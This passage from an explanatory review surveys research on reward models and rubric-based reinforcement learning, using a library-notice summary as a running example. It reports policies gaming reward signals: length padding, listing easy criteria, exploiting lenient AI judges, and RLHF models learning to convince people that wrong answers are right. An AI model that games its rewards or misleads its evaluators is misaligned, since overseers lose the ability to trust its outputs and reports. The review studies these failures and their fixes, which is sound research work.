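| Lowest agreement | −0.13 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.09 |
| Highest agreement | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| A spread of agreement levels | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| Random selection | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.60 |

Although all the labels came from the same project, the reward model trained on high-agreement pairs tracked accuracy best, while the one trained on pairs with a range of agreement levels tracked coherence and relevance best. This may be because people agree about plain errors but disagree about what matters most in a post.

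The difference may be partly due to chance, though. Gooding and Mansoor say that their random set had nearly the same mix of agreement levels as the spread set. If the mix determined which criterion a model learned, the two models should have had similar correlations with accuracy, but theirs were 0.69 and 0.35. The result for the low-agreement set is more convincing, because the model trained on it came last on every criterion.

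Gooding and Mansoor also used each reward model to train a small summarisation policy. The policy trained with the reward model from the spread of agreement levels had the highest ROUGE scores, and the one from the low-agreement set had the lowest. The high-agreement reward model did well on its own tests but failed to improve two of the three ROUGE measures. They suspect that reward models learn superficial signs of quality from easy comparisons. ROUGE may also have been a poor test of what the high-agreement model had learned, because it doesn't measure accuracy, the criterion on which that model was strongest.

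Later results from He and colleagues also favour comparisons of medium difficulty. They used a scale from 0 to 9, and training on pairs whose scores differed by 2 or 3 produced a better policy than training on pairs that differed by 1 (by 1.3 points on the benchmarks) or by at least 4 (by 5.4 points). Training was also 9.4 points more effective with pairs whose chosen answer scored 8 or more than with pairs whose chosen answer scored 6 or less. These effects are larger than any consistent effect of the guidelines in the same project.

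They also tested what happens when an answer's label can be predicted from its source. In their standard mix, either answer in a pair could come from the model in training or from another model. When all the chosen answers came from other models and all the rejected ones from the model itself, the model averaged 15.9 on three benchmarks, compared with 29.4 for the standard mix and 16.9 before training. With the sources reversed, it averaged 23.4. The judge scored the answers by the same instructions in every case. The researchers suspect that the model learned to tell the sources apart rather than what made an answer good. The same thing may have happened, less severely, with Song and colleagues' coarse scores, which mostly compared large language models with older systems.

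### Length as an unwritten criterion

The preference for length in OpenAI's 2020 reward model turned out to be a common problem. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, trained policies on three popular sets of preference labels for answers and conversations. They sorted the outputs into groups of similar length and measured how much the reward rose within each group. Any further rise must have come from the shift to longer outputs. They also replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded only closeness to a target length:

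reward = 1 − |length / target − 1|

The table gives average lengths in tokens and the share of comparisons in which AI judges preferred each trained policy to the original model.

| Labels | Length before and after | Reward gain not due to length | Preferred: reward model | Preferred: length formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People's choices between answers (WebGPT) | 100 / 230 | 2% | 58% | 56% |
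| Votes on technical answers (Stack Exchange) | 203 / 257 | 53% | 58% | 59% |
| Automatically generated labels for conversations (RLCD) | 59 / 94 | 27% | 63% | 64% |

A formula that ignores every criterion did about as well as a reward model trained on tens of thousands of labels. Any preference the AI judges may have for long answers can't fully explain this. On the WebGPT questions, the formula's answers averaged 118 tokens, while picking the longest of eight answers from the original model gave 141 tokens, and those answers were preferred only 48% of the time. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty stops the policy from padding its answers with repetition, so it has to reach the target length by adding description.

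They traced most of the problem to the reward models. When they balanced the WebGPT pairs so that longer answers won no more often than shorter ones, the correlation between reward and length fell from 0.72 to −0.13. The reward model's accuracy on held-out choices also fell, from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than guessing, so the model trained on the original pairs had apparently learned little besides a preference for length. A form of data augmentation halved the correlation with length without lowering accuracy.

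Reward models have improved since then. Liu, Zeng and colleagues tested their own models on pairs of responses in which style could mislead a judge about substance. Nine earlier reward models scored between 42% and 63% in the hardest condition, though several scored above 88% in the easiest. The main 8-billion-parameter Skywork model scored 86.5% in the hardest and 97.0% in the easiest. The researchers credit their more carefully checked training data for the improvement. Their test covers style in general rather than length alone. None of these experiments used summaries, where a length limit restricts how much a policy can lengthen its output.

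### A clear criterion and too little time

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) asked people to judge a model's outputs on correctness alone and gave them three to ten minutes to do it. The outputs were answers to difficult reading questions and solutions to programming problems, from the model before and after RLHF. The researchers had the right answers, so they could tell when people were wrong.

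After training, Wen and colleagues' models were better at convincing people that their answers were right but no better at the tasks. The rate at which people accepted wrong answers rose by 24.1% for reading questions and 18.3% for programming problems. Wen and colleagues hadn't set out to make the models persuasive. For the reading questions, they used a reward based on votes from Chatbot Arena, whose users often can't check the facts. The result fits Lang and colleagues' account of deceptive inflation.

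Disagreement about criteria can't explain the result, since correctness was the only criterion and it had a definite answer. A longer definition of correctness wouldn't have helped the participants much either. An annotator can check a summary of the library notice in a few seconds, but a summary of a long report or a day of meetings is more like these reading questions. For those summaries, telling annotators to judge accuracy may change few of their choices unless they also have the time or the tools to do it.

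## Training on written rubrics scored by AI judges

An AI judge can check a long list of criteria on every text a policy writes, which would take human annotators far too long. Since 2025, researchers have used such judges to put written criteria directly into the reward. An expert or a language model writes a rubric for each request. During training, the judge decides whether the policy's answer meets each criterion, and a formula combines the decisions into one number. This method needs no preference labels and usually no reward model, so a criterion can affect the reward without changing anyone's choice between answers. It can still have no effect if the rubric omits it or the judge misapplies it.

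In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program checks the answer to a mathematics problem or runs the policy's code. Rubrics extend this method to writing, most of which has no single correct answer to check. According to *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of the field, rubrics also help when a task does have a single correct answer, because judges can use them to penalise faulty reasoning that happens to reach it.

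### A rubric as a formula

In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) define the reward as

reward = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₖcₖ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ)

Each c is 1 if the judge finds that the answer meets the criterion and 0 if not. The weights w are 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for avoiding a common mistake.

The example below shows how the formula might apply to the two original summaries of the library notice. Summary A gives a false reopening date, and summary B omits any mention of returning books.

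| Criterion | Weight | Summary A | Summary B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives 3 March as the closing date | 1.0 | yes | yes |
| Says that the council expects the work to take about six weeks | 0.7 | no | yes |
| Tells borrowers to return books to Park Road | 0.7 | yes | no |
| Mentions that there are no late fees | 0.3 | yes | no |
| Contains nothing that the notice doesn't support | 0.9 | no | yes |
| Reward | | 0.56 | 0.72 |

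If the judge overlooks the false reopening date, A gets full marks. If the rubric lacks the last criterion, A wins by 0.74 to 0.63 even when the judge makes no mistakes.

### Early gains

Gunjal and colleagues had OpenAI models use reference answers to write 7 to 20 criteria for each of about 40,000 medical and science questions. They then trained Qwen2.5, a 7-billion-parameter model. The best rubric method gave the judge the whole rubric and asked for a single score instead of adding up separate decisions. Compared with training on a judge's plain score from 1 to 10, this method scored up to 31% higher on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations with criteria written by physicians, and up to 7% higher on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test. A fixed list of general criteria did worse than criteria written for each question.

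The reference answers accounted for part of the gain. In a smaller experiment on HealthBench, training on the plain score reached 23.9%, and giving the judge a reference answer raised this to 31.7%. Rubrics written without reference answers did about as well (32.0%), while rubrics written with them reached 35.9%, slightly above the physicians' own rubrics (34.8%). The main HealthBench result calls for some caution because GPT-4o-mini was the judge in both training and testing. GPQA-Diamond avoids this problem because its questions have definite right answers, but the gain there was smaller.

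In *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025) instead used criteria to build preference pairs. A language model looked at several attempts at a request, listed the ways an answer could fail, and turned them into weighted yes-or-no questions. An AI judge scored two answers on every question, with a program helping on checks such as counting letters. The researchers kept the 40% of pairs that differed most on at least one question and trained on them with DPO.

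Training on checklists was the only method compared that improved the model on all five benchmarks. On InFoBench, which measures how many of a request's requirements an answer meets, the model's score rose from 78.1% to 84.1%. With the same judge and no checklist, the score fell to 76.1%, and with ratings on four fixed qualities it rose only to 80.0%. But a conventional reward model did much better than the checklists on one test of general conversation. In early trials, the model sometimes wrote an overview of the answer instead of the answer itself, so the researchers added a requirement to every checklist that the answer address the request directly, without unnecessary or off-topic material.

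Another approach keeps the reward model but gives it the criteria along with the texts. In *RewardAnything*, Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to read a stated principle, such as a preference for concise language without jargon, and rank several answers by it. On 50 principles that it hadn't seen in training, the model put pairs of answers in the right order 81.9% of the time. A version trained and tested without the principles managed 67.4%, since it had to fit one ranking to many different criteria. (Four AI models supplied the correct rankings, and two people checked each one.)

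With such a model, developers can change what they reward by rewriting a sentence instead of collecting new labels. Yu and colleagues also tested it on pairs of answers, one correct and concise, the other wrong but detailed. The model chose the correct answer 84.4% of the time when instructed to put accuracy above style and length. Conventional reward models scored between 35% and 56% on the same pairs.

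### Judges that give credit too easily

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) separated mistakes by the judge from gaps in the rubric. They trained Qwen2.5 on medical and science rubrics with either a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, or a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. Three leading models from different companies then applied the same rubrics to the same answers, so any disagreement had to come from the judges.

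The researchers looked at the criteria that the training judge had just started marking as met. With the weak judge, all three leading models rejected 39% of these new credits early in the medical training and 65% at the end. With the stronger judge, the rate stayed between 15% and 21%. The policy trained with the weak judge also peaked on HealthBench partway through training and then lost a quarter of its gain, while the other policy kept improving.

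The judge made three kinds of mistake about equally often. It gave credit when an answer met only part of a criterion, when the answer only implied the required claim, or when the answer mentioned a related topic instead of the claim itself. Such a judge might credit library summary A with the council's estimate because the summary contains the words "six weeks". The stronger judge made about a seventh as many mistakes, in much the same proportions.

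### Rubrics that leave things out

Even with the stronger judge in the medical run, judgments made with and without the rubrics conflicted. Three leading models preferred the trained policy's answers to the original model's on 85.8% of prompts when they applied the rubrics, but preferred the original model's on 78.4% when they didn't. On seven-point scales, the trained policy scored 1.07 points higher than the original model for completeness, but 0.85 lower for factual correctness, 1.10 lower for relevance and 2.91 lower for conciseness.

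A likely reason is that about 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded an answer for containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, while less than 9% penalised errors or unwanted material. Listing facts that an answer should include is much easier than listing every way it could mislead or ramble. During training, the share of "include this" criteria that the policy met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of "avoid this" criteria it met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The answers became longer and contained more false claims. Mahmoud and colleagues point out that this evidence is correlational, since they didn't rebalance the rubrics and retrain.

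Without the rubric, the three models still rated general qualities, including conciseness, and the wording of such a prompt can greatly affect the results. *Eat Your Precision* (Ryu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reused this prompt to judge its own policies. One policy beat the original model 20.7% of the time with this prompt and 88.6% of the time with a different one. We should therefore be careful about judging how much worse the policies became from the three models' ratings, although the decline in factual correctness would matter under almost any criteria.

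### Equal pay for unequal effort

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), which appeared in September, puts much of the blame on the weighted sum. If pᵢ is the chance that an answer meets criterion i, the expected reward is

(w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₖpₖ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ)

Raising the chance of meeting a criterion by ten percentage points raises the expected reward in proportion to the criterion's weight, however hard the criterion is to meet. With equal weights, correctly deciding whether a patient needs emergency care adds as much reward as reminding the patient to drink water. A small model may lack the medical reasoning needed for the decision, but the reminder requires almost none. A policy can therefore make up for the reward it loses by omitting the decision by adding easy advice.

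Before training anything, the researchers tested this incentive by editing the original model's answers to 300 clinical cases and recording how the reward changed. They also tried two other rewards. The first grouped the same criteria and gave credit for a group only if the answer met every criterion in it. The second rewrote each group as a single description and added a failure clause, which cancels the group's credit if the answer has a serious fault, such as delaying urgent care.

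| Edit to the answer | Criteria summed | Same criteria in groups | Groups with failure clauses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name a specific item without analysing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +2.2 |
| Name only the topic | −0.4 | +0.6 | −3.8 |
| Add an unnecessary high-risk test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −5.8 |
| Delete the most important advice | −0.9 | −0.8 | −2.2 |

Paraphrasing an answer without changing its meaning moved each reward by about one point, so changes of that size are noise. Deleting the most important advice lowered the summed reward by no more than that, while naming an item raised it by 7.3 points. Even with failure clauses, naming an item raised the reward about as much as deleting the advice lowered it.

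The researchers then trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on the different rewards. They measured coverage of HealthBench's detailed criteria and also used separate criteria that physicians had agreed on and that were not used in training. These separate criteria cover whether the answer gets the main decision right, for example by stating clearly that the patient needs emergency care.

| Reward used in training | Coverage | Physicians' separate criteria |
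|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Criteria summed | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Criteria summed, answers 42% shorter | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Same criteria in groups | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| One score for the whole rubric | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| Groups with failure clauses | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| A single group with a failure clause | 33.5 | 36.9 |

Training on the sum raised coverage but more than halved the score on the physicians' criteria. Given the message "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote nearly 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case. Shortening the answers hardly helped, but combining the criteria differently did.

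Grouping would also change the result for the library summaries. Suppose the rubric has no accuracy criterion, and we put the closing date and the six-week estimate in one group and the books and late fees in another. Summary A now gets credit only for the second group, so its reward drops from 0.74 to 0.37. Summary B stays at 0.63 and wins, although the criteria and their weights haven't changed.

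Mahmoud and colleagues had attributed the harm to missing criteria, and the new results show that summing the scores also contributes. But the best alternative to summing recovered only about 40% of the loss, and the version with a single group, which had nothing to sum, still finished 17 points below the original model. Missing criteria and mistakes by the training judge could both account for the rest.

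The effect also varied by subject. On comparable measures, training on the sum lowered the score by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but raised it by 16.0 in writing. The researchers don't know why writing improved.

### Rewarding precision as well as coverage

Ryu and colleagues changed the formula in another way. A rubric sum measures how much of the wanted content an answer includes, but not how much of the answer is worth having. They therefore added precision, the share of the answer's sentences that are both necessary and factually correct. To decide which sentences are necessary, they give each criterion one credit and divide it equally among the sentences that address it. Repeating a point leaves less credit for each sentence, and a sentence with too little doesn't count. The reward is

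2 × precision × coverage / (precision + coverage)

which is high only if both parts are.

One of summary A's two sentences contains the false reopening date, so its precision is 0.5. With the four coverage criteria from the example, its reward is 0.60. Summary B's only sentence is correct and necessary, so its precision is 1 and its reward is 0.77. B gets the higher reward because the judge checks every sentence for accuracy, even though the rubric doesn't mention it.

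The table shows results for Qwen2.5 on medical questions, with GPT-5.4 as the evaluator.

| Reward used in training | Coverage | Precision | Length compared with original | Preferred to original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 22.6% | 46.6% | 1.0 | – |
| Rubric sum | 35.7% | 25.5% | 3.8 | 3.1% |
| Rubric sum with two general criteria added | 37.6% | 27.6% | 3.5 | 4.3% |
| Judge's overall preference | 27.5% | 47.5% | 1.5 | 65.4% |
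| Precision and coverage | 32.5% | 53.2% | 1.5 | 68.0% |

The two general criteria, that every part of the answer be necessary and every claim correct, describe what precision measures. Adding them to a long sum of other criteria made almost no difference. When the judge instead applied them to each sentence and the researchers combined the result with coverage using the formula above, GPT-5.4 preferred the trained policy 44.0% of the time. How a criterion enters the formula can evidently matter more than whether the rubric contains it.

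Training on the judge's overall preference did nearly as well in these comparisons but reduced coverage more. In science, where the rubric sum had done less harm, adding precision raised the preference for the trained policy from 38.6% to 61.5%. The method also depends on the judge recognising unnecessary sentences, and the training judge's decisions on this correlated at only 0.53 with those of stronger models.

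### Repairing the rubric before training

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, look for gaps in a rubric before any policy can exploit them. A language model writes a deliberately bad answer that meets every criterion. If a separate judge confirms that the answer is flawed, another model revises the rubric to catch the flaw, and the process repeats for up to seven rounds. One rubric checked only that an answer named Paris as the capital of France, so an answer that placed Paris in Asia received full marks. The revised rubric also checked the location.

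Across nine test sets, the repaired rubrics picked the better of two answers 77.1% of the time, compared with 70.1% for rubrics a model wrote in one attempt and 74.0% for the best competing method. The number of criteria hardly grew, so the gain seems to have come from better criteria. Accuracy fell to 71.7% when the model only described possible faults instead of writing the bad answers.

The researchers then trained three policies on rubrics from several methods, and the repaired rubrics gave the best result on 13 of 15 measures. They still led when the evaluation corrected for length and formatting. The researchers acknowledge that this is indirect evidence of less reward hacking. Repairs can't fix faults that the attacking model never produces, and a mistake by the judge can add a bad criterion to the rubric.

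### Coping with an imperfect judge

Grouping, precision and repair mainly change what gets rewarded. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) keep the rubric unchanged and try to make the judge's mistakes harder to exploit. At each training step they ignore a random selection of the criteria, which is the same for every answer to a given request. A trick that satisfies one criterion then raises the reward only some of the time.

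Suppose an answer leads the average of its rivals by dₖ points on criterion k. If each criterion has a probability f of dropping out, the answer's total lead has

average = (1 − f) × (d₁ + d₂ + … + dₖ)

variance = f(1 − f) × (d₁² + d₂² + … + dₖ²)

When f is one half, a 1-point lead has a standard deviation of 0.5 if it comes from a single criterion and 0.16 if it comes equally from ten. Answers that are better on many criteria therefore get a steadier reward than answers that exploit one. Yang, Guo and colleagues offer this as an intuition, not as an established explanation of their results.

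GPT-4o-mini was the training judge, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 was a stronger judge used as a check. With no criteria dropped, the stronger judge's score for an 8-billion-parameter policy on medical questions peaked at 31.2% after about 240 steps and then fell, while the training judge's score kept rising. Dropping about half the criteria raised the stronger judge's average score late in training from 28.2% to 30.1% in medicine and from 50.4% to 57.4% in science. Dropping 60% in medicine was slightly worse than dropping none.

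Dropout has almost no downside, but it only slows the decline. In science, the score still fell 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 without dropout. In medicine, the peaks were almost the same (31.5% and 31.2%), so a developer who knew when to stop would have gained little from dropout. Both judges scored answers against written criteria, so we can't tell from this experiment whether dropout helps with unwritten ones.

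It is hard to know when to stop training, because the training judge's score does not show when to do so. Mahmoud and colleagues found a signal in the policy itself. They had the policy write answers with the rubric in its instructions, then measured how much less likely it was to write the same answers without the rubric. This gap narrows as the policy learns to meet the criteria unprompted. In all four of their main runs, the gap closely tracked the rubric scores from the three leading models and was smallest within 100 steps of the point where those scores peaked.

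In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested the detection of reward hacking by planting a fault in the judge. They gave the policy a bonus for one feature at a time, such as certain words or praise for its own answer. The policy learned to exploit the bonus in six of eight runs, after 68 to 478 steps, and did so sooner when good answers already tended to contain the feature.

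An AI agent then searched the training logs without access to the bonus. It located the start of the hacking to within 20 steps on average, whereas simpler monitors that examined each step separately missed it in three of the six runs. The agent doesn't correct the problem, though. The researchers also tested it on only one small policy and with one planted fault at a time, while real judges are likely to have several at once.

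### How much carries over to summaries

Most of these experiments used medical and scientific questions. Summaries should be easier because the judge can check accuracy against the source text without knowing any medicine, and a length limit prevents the policy from writing nearly four times as much. But within that limit, a weighted sum could still reward a policy for including the late fees instead of keeping the word "expects".

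When Song and colleagues trained a summarisation policy on coverage alone, accuracy and conciseness, which together resemble precision, fell only slightly. In Ryu and colleagues' medical experiment, training on a summed rubric score cut precision almost in half. But Song and colleagues' policy learned from summaries that other models had already written. It couldn't try new summaries during training and learn which tricks the judge would reward, so the small losses don't show that summarisation is safe from this kind of hacking.

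A 2025 project by Jhaveri and colleagues, which Ryu and colleagues describe, is a closer test. It used reinforcement learning to train models to write clinical notes from a dialogue, a task much like summarising. The reward combined the share of the note's claims that the dialogue supported with the share of the dialogue's claims that appeared in the note, using the same formula as the precision-and-coverage reward above. A note that included everything important but also invented a great deal would therefore score poorly.
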